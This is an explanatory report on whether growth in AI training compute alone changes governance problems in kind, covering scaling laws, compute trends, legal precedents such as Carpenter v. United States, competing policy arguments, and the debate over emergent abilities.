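# Does growth in AI model scale alone change governance problems qualitatively?

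## What does "scale" mean for an AI model, and how fast is it growing?

AI governance determines who may build and use AI systems, under what conditions, and who is responsible for the harm they cause. It includes statutes, court rulings, and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Much of the relevant law, on product safety, discrimination or data protection, is older than the models it now has to cover. Since 2020, developers have increased the computing power used to train the leading language models roughly 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a running set of estimates from a nonprofit research institute.

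People disagree about how this growth affects governance. Some think it has created new kinds of problems and made existing regulation obsolete. Others think it has mostly made old problems bigger, or that the important changes are new training methods and the number of people who now use AI. The disagreement is partly about words, because "scale" can refer to several quantities that grow at different speeds and for different reasons.

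### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and multiplies and adds numbers to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters start out close to random. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

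Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during a training run. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed.

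Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters means going back through the network, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP.

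Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published the numbers. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

At the speeds Meta reported, one of the Nvidia H100 chips it used would need about 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic. Meta ran up to 16,000 of them at once.

The rule covers only the final run through the training text. Like most published estimates of "training compute", it leaves out test runs, failed runs and everything a developer does to the model afterwards. This omission matters more now than it did a few years ago.

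### Where the compute goes

Developers use compute on a model in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Pretraining is the next-token prediction just described, which gives the model its general knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, often with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes a good part of the compute.

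*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the later stages of training as using far less compute than pretraining. That description fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, although more pretraining compute also continues to help.

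Inference is the running of a finished model. It takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, less than training does, because the parameters are not being adjusted. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. One way inference compute can grow without a larger model is through longer reasoning. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer uses about a hundred times as much compute per question as a model of the same size that gives only the answer. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

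Having more users also increases the total compute a model uses. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running the model takes 2, so inference uses more compute than pretraining once the model has processed over three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If that many people each used 10,000 tokens a week on a model like Llama 3.1 405B, inference compute would pass pretraining compute in about seven weeks.

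A legislator who worries about the scale of AI may be thinking of the 700 million users, while an engineer who uses the same word means FLOP. Either can grow without the other. A company can serve ten times as many people without changing its model, or train a model with ten times the compute without releasing it.

### What more training compute buys

The most dependable effect of more training compute is better prediction of text. Developers measure this as pretraining loss, which the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens in the test text. A model that gives "chocolate" a probability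 of 10% scores 2.30 on that token, and one that gives it 20% scores 1.61, which is better because lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among seven tokens.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they had trained language models across a wide range of sizes. They found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent near 0.05:

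L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, and perplexity would fall from 7.4 to 5.9. Another tenfold increase would cut the loss by a further 11%, to 1.59. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. These returns are small for the money, but companies were willing to spend because the returns are regular. A developer could train a few small models, draw a line through their results, and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

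Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, concluded from training more than 400 models that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. The group tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and had used about the same compute on far less text. Their formula also includes a constant for the loss that scale cannot remove, because text is never wholly predictable. As a model approaches that floor, each tenfold increase in scale reduces the loss by less than the simple power law implies.

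Scaling laws describe a model's loss, which is an average over tokens, rather than what the model can do. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but the practical abilities that concern regulators are tied to compute more loosely.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, training compute grows 25-fold in two years, the time it took for the number of transistors on a chip to double under Moore's Law.

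Better chips therefore explain only part of the growth. Developers also use more chips at once and run them for longer. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects that to stop around 2027, because instead of starting a run longer than about nine months, a developer would do better to wait and start later with newer chips and methods. If training time stopped growing and the other trends continued, fivefold growth a year would fall to about 3.6-fold.

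All these figures are outside estimates, and they have become harder to make. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The largest known training run in Epoch's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Other companies may well have exceeded that without publishing anything that would let outsiders tell.

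Chips are easier to count than training runs because the companies that sell them report revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The total includes chips that have since been retired. By this measure, world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year examined in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. An older Epoch AI estimate put growth at about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has also slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown that are not yet statistically significant.

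In some years, computing capacity at individual sites and companies has grown faster than the world total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, held 200,000 AI chips. By November 2026 the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

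These growth rates cannot all continue indefinitely. If a frontier run's compute grows fivefold a year and its length grows 1.4-fold, it needs about 3.6 times as much computing power each year. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing only 2.6-fold, so the biggest runs are using a rising share of the world's AI chips. This is possible for now because, as Epoch AI finds, much of the world's AI compute is held outside the top laboratories. Once those laboratories hold most of it, their compute can grow no faster than chip production does.

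### Why parameter counts have become a poor guide

In 2020 a model's parameter count was a fair summary of its scale, and journalists still use it. It has since become less informative, partly because Chinchilla showed that a smaller model trained on more text can beat a larger one, but more because sparse models have spread. A sparse model divides much of its network into blocks, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. The N in 6ND then has to count only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, which are a minority of the total. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but its training took less than a tenth of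 the compute.

Many of the most capable models have no published parameter count. OpenAI withheld both the size and the training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, and such secrecy is now common among the leading companies. Even when OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining loss in November 2026, it plotted them by date. Raschka welcomed the disclosure but said he would still like to see the same plot against training FLOP.

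Training compute is the better measure, though it is also an imperfect guide to quality. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find xAI's Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the other companies' improvements in method.

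### What "alone" means

From here on, "scale" means training compute and the parameters and training tokens it supports. "Alone" means that method, data quality, use and the number of users stay fixed. Introducing a reinforcement learning stage and letting a model reason for longer before it answers are both changes of method. Growth from a million users to a billion may matter to a regulator, but it does not count as growth in scale.

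In practice, developers change the recipe with every generation, and they may eventually have to. By Hoffmann's proportions, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which for Llama 3.1 405B would mean 156 trillion tokens. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* collects estimates that language models will use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. After that, developers who want more text must generate it artificially or find it elsewhere, and data quality no longer stays fixed.

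The comparison is still the right one, because without it we would attribute every consequence of modern AI to size. Suppose a company trains two models in the same way, on text of the same quality, but uses a hundred times as much compute for the second. It then offers both to the same number of people for the same purposes. Would the second model create a problem that lawmakers could not handle by changing a number in an existing rule, hiring more staff to enforce it, or extending it to a wider range of people and products?

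## When is a governance problem different in kind, not only larger?

Lawmakers can repair a strained rule in three ways, each more drastic than the last. They can adjust it by changing a number in it or paying for more people to enforce it. They can extend it to a wider range of people or things. Or they can replace it with another type of rule. In this report, a governance problem is different in kind when only replacing the rule can handle it, and any other problem, however large, is a bigger version of an old one.

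US deposit insurance is an example of adjustment. When the federal government began insuring bank deposits in 1934, it covered up to $2,500 per depositor. As prices and savings rose, Congress raised the limit several times, to $250,000 by 2008, but kept the rule itself the same.

E-cigarettes required regulators to extend an existing law. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes and some other tobacco products. E-cigarettes, which burn no tobacco, were then a novelty. In 2016 the agency brought them under the same statute, so their makers had to meet requirements Congress had written with cigarettes in mind.

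A governance problem can change in kind without any new sort of harm, if the old harm becomes so common that the old type of rule no longer works. This happened with industrial accidents in the United States. A nineteenth-century worker whose hand was crushed in a machine had to sue the employer and prove negligence. As factories and railways multiplied such injuries, several legislatures first extended the old rule by making employers liable in more situations. From 1911 the states replaced it with workers' compensation, under which the employer's insurance pays a set amount whoever was at fault.

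A repaired rule "handles" a problem if it still does roughly the job lawmakers made it for, with drawbacks they would still accept. Applying this test takes judgment. It also requires considering what would have happened without a new statute, because passing one does not show that it was needed. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in a single two-year US Congress. That count is good evidence of how much legislators wanted to act, but very poor evidence that older law had failed.

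### Earlier arguments about "more" and "different"

"More Is Different" (1972), by the physicist P. W. Anderson, is the best-known statement that quantity can turn into quality. It argued that knowing the laws that govern a system's parts is not enough to work out how a large collection of them will behave. Anderson compared molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a small pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and the nitrogen flips from one side of the hydrogens to the other about 30 billion times a second. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. A sugar molecule, with dozens of atoms, in practice never flips, so it remains left-handed or right-handed. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but chemists need the idea of handedness only for those that don't flip, such as sugar.

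A governance problem can change in kind without the change being sudden or surprising, though people who discuss AI often assume otherwise. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack. McKenzie writes that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be either necessary or sufficient for emergence. In law, likewise, industrial injuries mounted over decades, in plain view, and still led to a new type of rule. Whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow is therefore a separate question from whether they change what regulators must do.

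The analogy with physics is limited because a chemist can measure whether a molecule flips, but no instrument measures whether a rule has failed. Philosophers met this difficulty when they began to write about computers. James Moor's "What Is Computer Ethics?" (1985) observed that computers let people do things for which no policy exists, and called these gaps policy vacuums. Often people must clear up a conceptual muddle before they can fill the gap. For example, they had to decide whether a computer program was more like a text, an idea or a machine before they could decide who may copy it. Once people settle the concept, though, extending an old rule may fill the vacuum, as when the US Congress confirmed in 1980 that copyright covers programs. A policy vacuum is therefore a reason to look for a change in kind, but does not establish one.

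Deborah Johnson's textbook *Computer Ethics* (1985) takes the more conservative view that the moral issues computers raise are new species of familiar ones, such as privacy, property and responsibility. In "Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology" (1996), Walter Maner argued instead that some problems could not have arisen without computers and have no satisfactory analogy outside computing. He traced some of these problems to the cheapness of computing. A bank programmer who skims half a cent a month from 100,000 accounts makes $30,000 in five years, while each customer loses 30 cents and probably never notices. A pickpocket could not profitably steal such small sums from so many people. Johnson's view seems to fit this example better, at least in law, because a prosecutor can add up the half-cents and charge the programmer with theft. But Maner was right to look at cost, since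 many rules work only because something is expensive, even though they don't mention the expense.

Lawyers had the same debate in the same years. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law in 1996 that its subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, including cases about sales, people who were kicked, veterinary care and racing licences. Easterbrook argued that students should study contracts, negligence and property to understand these cases, because a course on horses would touch on all of those fields without explaining any of them. He thought lawyers should get the general rules right and then apply them to computers.

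"The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach" (Lawrence Lessig, 1999) uses the sale of pornography to children as an example. A law against it works fairly well in a shop, because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is twelve. The operator of a website in 1999 could not. The law had relied on the unstated assumption that sellers can see roughly how old their customers are, and the design of the network made that assumption false. Lessig suggested that legislators might do better to regulate the design, for instance by having browsers signal that the user is a child. That would be a different type of rule, aimed at software makers instead of sellers.

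To apply the three degrees of repair in practice, one looks for the unstated fact on which the old rule depends and asks whether the technology has removed it. If it has not, Easterbrook's advice is sound. Dickinson has recently renewed that advice for AI, arguing that tort, contract and criminal law can govern it as they governed earlier inventions. Dickinson also argues that rules written for one technology tend to stay in force after they stop being useful, because agencies are slow to revise them.

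In "Recurring Dilemmas: The Law's Race to Keep Up with Technological Change" (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses offered a finer classification. New technology can create a need for special rules, make it uncertain how existing rules apply, make a rule cover too much or too little, or make it obsolete. In vitro fertilisation, which Bennett Moses had written about earlier, created uncertainty. When one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, a statute that mentions "the mother" does not identify either of them. A court or legislature can resolve this by deciding who counts as the mother. Only obsolescence and some needs for special rules suggest that existing law should be replaced. Most legal problems created by technology are milder, so a law described as "outdated" may not need replacing.

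### Carpenter v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which did not involve AI, is the clearest modern case of judges changing a rule because of scale and price. Cell phone location records had become far more plentiful and very cheap to obtain.

In 2011 police arrested four men over a string of robberies at Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores around Detroit. One confessed and named accomplices, including Timothy Carpenter. A mobile phone connects to nearby antennas several times a minute, and the phone company logs which antenna it used and when. Prosecutors obtained Carpenter's records through court orders that required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation. A search warrant requires probable cause, a much higher standard. The records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. An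 FBI agent used them to place Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies. A jury convicted Carpenter, and the judge sentenced him to more than 100 years in prison.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but under the existing rule, the third-party doctrine, the police had not searched Carpenter. The Court had held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a customer has no protected interest in a bank's records of his account, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that a caller has none in the numbers he dials, because each had given the information to a company. Carpenter had likewise "shared" his location with the phone company. Every federal appeals court to consider the question had let the government obtain such records without a warrant.

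The Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion relied heavily on cost. Before digital records, police could follow a suspect for a short while, but doing so for months was so difficult and expensive that they rarely tried. (Two officers tailing Carpenter round the clock for 127 days would have put in about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person.) That expense had protected everybody's privacy without any need for a court ruling. Now the government could get the same information "at practically no expense". Phone companies also kept the records for up to five years, on all of the country's roughly 400 million devices, so police could trace a suspect's movements from before they suspected him.

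Roberts also rejected the idea that people hand over their location by choice, because a phone creates cell-site records whenever it is on and hardly anyone can manage without one. The majority called these records a "qualitatively different category" from dialled numbers and bank records, and held that police must generally get a warrant for them.

The Court could have extended, adjusted or replaced the existing rule. The government wanted it to extend the doctrine of *Smith* and *Miller* to a new kind of business record. As a fallback, both sides suggested an adjustment under which police would need a warrant only for records covering more than a set length of time. Carpenter's lawyers proposed 24 hours and the government seven days. The Court replaced the rule for these records with a warrant requirement. Because warrants are centuries old, one could equally describe the decision as an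 extension of the warrant rule. To keep the classification from depending on the description, the rule to test must be the one that governed the conduct beforehand. For phone-location records, that rule required no warrant, and the Court abandoned it. The decision therefore counts as a replacement, even though the new rule was already familiar from elsewhere.

The four dissenters each wrote an opinion. Justice Kennedy, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the majority had drawn its line in the wrong place. He argued that banks and card companies also keep vast, cheap, searchable records of nearly everyone, and that those reveal more about a person than a cell-antenna log that places him somewhere within a dozen to several hundred city blocks. He added that Congress had already considered the matter and set a standard for court orders. Thomas wanted to abandon the test of reasonable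 expectations of privacy and ask whose property the police had searched. Alito stressed the difference between officers searching a man's papers and an order requiring a company to produce its own, and wanted legislators to make any change. Justice Gorsuch thought the third-party doctrine indefensible and would have asked whether the records were in some sense Carpenter's own.

The majority held only that obtaining seven days' worth of records was a search, and declined to say whether police could take a shorter period of records freely. Kennedy objected to this as an "arbitrary 6-day cutoff". Gorsuch made the same objection, asking why it should be seven days and not ten, three, or one. He also noted that the seven days came from a request to Sprint, which had produced only two days' worth.

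This is a fair complaint about the number, but it proves less than it appears to. Heaps of sand exist even though no particular grain turns a few grains into a heap. Legislators set speed limits and voting ages knowing that the neighbouring number would have done as well. Kennedy's complaint about categories is harder to answer. If low cost and completeness made the difference, they should also make a difference for bank records, yet the majority did not overrule *Miller*.

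In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of phone location data was a search, rejecting an appeals court panel's view that this was too little data to count as one. Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google's service logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the warrant had been reasonable, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) records. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), described the ruling as a significant extension of *Carpenter*.

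One reading of the two decisions is that the important change was the growth in the stock of records on everybody, not the amount taken from one suspect. The stock grew because there were many phones and storage was cheap, and police could take two hours or 127 days of records from it with equal ease. *Carpenter* therefore supports the general claim that quantity can force a change of rule, but it is not evidence on whether the size of an AI model is that sort of quantity.

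### The argument that AI has changed the problem

Most of the case for a change in kind comes from two papers. The first is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford University. They define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The EU AI Act's later term, "general-purpose AI model", covers much the same thing. The paper highlights two features of these models. The first is emergence, which means that a model's behaviour arises from training without anyone having designed it. The second is homogenisation, which means that many systems rely on the same few models. By 2021 nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models, such as Google's BERT, so a flaw in one of those could reappear in every product built on it. An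 inspector who examined the products one at a time would keep finding the same flaw but could not correct it in any of them.

The second is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which discusses models capable enough to endanger public safety. It identifies three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may miss them until after release. Deployed models are hard to make reliably safe because users find ways around the safeguards. Capabilities also spread as others copy, steal or independently rebuild a model. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report to government, and enforcement, possibly including licences.

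Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody specifies in advance everything that a large general-purpose model can do, and its developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release.
2. Developers cannot reliably prevent harmful use of a model once people have access to it.
3. Dangerous abilities spread, and no one can recall a model that others have already downloaded.
4. Existing rules mostly apply to a finished product with a known purpose, or to a person who has already caused harm.
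5. Adjusting or extending such rules would therefore come too late, and governments need a rule of another type, which binds the developer before release.

The argument has the same structure as Lessig's. Ordinary product law depends on the maker knowing what the product does and being able to withdraw it. A toaster company does not discover new capabilities in its toasters a year after launch, and it can recall a model that catches fire. The first three premises amount to a claim that those conditions no longer hold.

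Researchers can test each of the three. They can compare what developers predicted about a model with what people later found it could do, measure how often determined users defeat its safeguards, and measure how long others take to match it with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The premise about existing rules can be checked by reading the law, and it is only partly true. A drug company must prove a medicine safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate before its design carries passengers. A government could adapt either rule for AI. By the test used for *Carpenter*, that would still replace the existing approach to software developers, who have mostly been free to release what they like, but lawmakers would not have to invent the replacement.

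As an argument that scale is responsible, its weak point is that only the premise about unexpected abilities is obviously connected to size. Users can get around small models' safeguards through prompting too. Small models also spread more easily than large ones because they need less storage and computing power. Someone could accept every premise and the conclusion and still think that generality or open release was mainly responsible for the problem.

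### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The leading statement of the other side is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Their view contrasts with pictures of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

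Critics attacked the essay mostly over safety. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted its account of slow effects on jobs, but argued that AI is abnormal because its risks can be unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their reply separates two arguments that readers had tended to run together, one about economic effects and one about misuse. With that distinction in place, the position is this:

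1. A new ability changes the economy only after companies build products around it and organisations reorganise their work, which is slow and leaves time to adapt.
2. Criminals and other attackers need not wait for any of that, so the danger of misuse depends on whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more.
3. Governments can tilt that balance towards defenders by investing in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.
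4. Attempts to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation are costly, and they fail as soon as someone releases a comparable model.
5. Governments should therefore rely mainly on resilience and ordinary lawmaking.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from software security. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software odd inputs until it crashes, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions cause harm. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds knocked out leading shopping sites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at serious risk. For biological weapons, they rely on the steps that come after information, such as obtaining materials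 and equipment and acquiring practical skill, where governments can intervene by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They argue against restriction by citing the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear controls have lasted better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They also mention a counterexample, the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. History has examples for both sides, and which ones apply depends on the disputed question of which past technology AI most resembles.

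Kapoor and Narayanan's category of "extraordinary" intervention overlaps with replacement but is not the same. An extraordinary intervention restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. A licensing law passed by Congress after years of debate would be a replacement, but it would not bypass the normal process. A president who used emergency powers to change one number in an export rule would be acting in an extraordinary way but making only an adjustment. Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals, such as rewards for people who report security flaws in public systems, are adjustments or extensions. Their position therefore amounts to denying that AI misuse is a new kind of problem. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors assess recent scholarship, pointed out that this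 is not a case against AI legislation in general, because their argument does not cover laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not imply that AI is normal. The logic is right, since industrial accidents increased gradually and negligence law still could not deal with them. But gradual change does give lawmakers time to try the milder repairs first and see whether they work.

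Evidence can test three of the premises. Economists can track how quickly firms adopt AI and what happens to employment. Security researchers can record whether defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers exploit them, though a good record there would not show that defenders would keep up in biology, where nobody can distribute a fix overnight. Researchers can also measure the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, which Kapoor and Narayanan put at a few months at most. How much freedom to give up for how much safety, and who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete, are questions of values.

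The two camps agree on more facts than their titles suggest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that policymakers will have to respond to effects nobody can foresee, and said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They see this unpredictability as a reason to build general defences, while Anderljung's group sees it as a reason to examine models before release. The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from how quickly open-weight models catch up. If these models can match a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) within months, then dangerous abilities do proliferate, as Anderljung's group feared. But a licence that delays their spread by only a few months may achieve too little to justify the burden it imposes, unless governments use that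 time to prepare.

Whether scale itself is responsible depends largely on the premise about unexpected abilities. Researchers can test that premise directly by training models of several sizes in the same way and checking whether the larger models' abilities could have been predicted from the smaller ones.

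## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Developers can predict a large language model's pretraining loss before training it, but often cannot predict what the model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Loss is averaged over a large body of text, and any one task accounts for a tiny part of it, so performance on that task can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

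One example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. OpenAI trained every size on the same number of tokens, so this comes close to a test of scale alone.

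Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic thought the combination was awkward for governance. Predictable loss encourages companies to build ever larger models, but no one can be sure beforehand that a larger model will be unable to do something harmful.

### The evidence for emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and inferred that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rises well above it. Many of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question without changing the model's parameters.

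| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the working, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Doing better on maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
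| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These models date from 2020 to 2022, and most of the tests are easy for today's leading models. The table still shows that there was no single size at which models became capable, since the compute at which abilities appeared varies by a factor of about 28,000.

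Word in Context also shows that experts can misjudge what scale will do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it beat chance.

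But factors other than size also mattered. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. One group found that training models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The size at which an ability first appears therefore depends on the methods used at the time as well as on the ability itself.

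### How the choice of metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting each token right then rises smoothly too. But a researcher who marks an answer right only if all of its *n* tokens are right is measuring something else:

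whole-answer accuracy ≈ (per-token accuracy)^n

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that they are not, but found that the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
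| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look more sudden. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets one answer in a thousand right, so a test with 100 questions will usually record a score of zero.

We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate per-digit accuracy. If we treat the answer to a three-digit sum as three independent digits, GPT-3's scores of 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion correspond to about 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but the smaller model had clearly made progress toward learning addition. OpenAI also had no model between these two sizes, and a curve with no points in between will look abrupt whatever its true shape.

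Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. They also asked many more questions under the all-or-nothing score and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

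"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and finds that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The paper also produces apparent emergent abilities in small image models by introducing a score that counts an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error falls below a cutoff.

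Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete. They had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise, and some of the jumps were on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right. Schaeffer's group replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit for moving the right option from fourth place to second.

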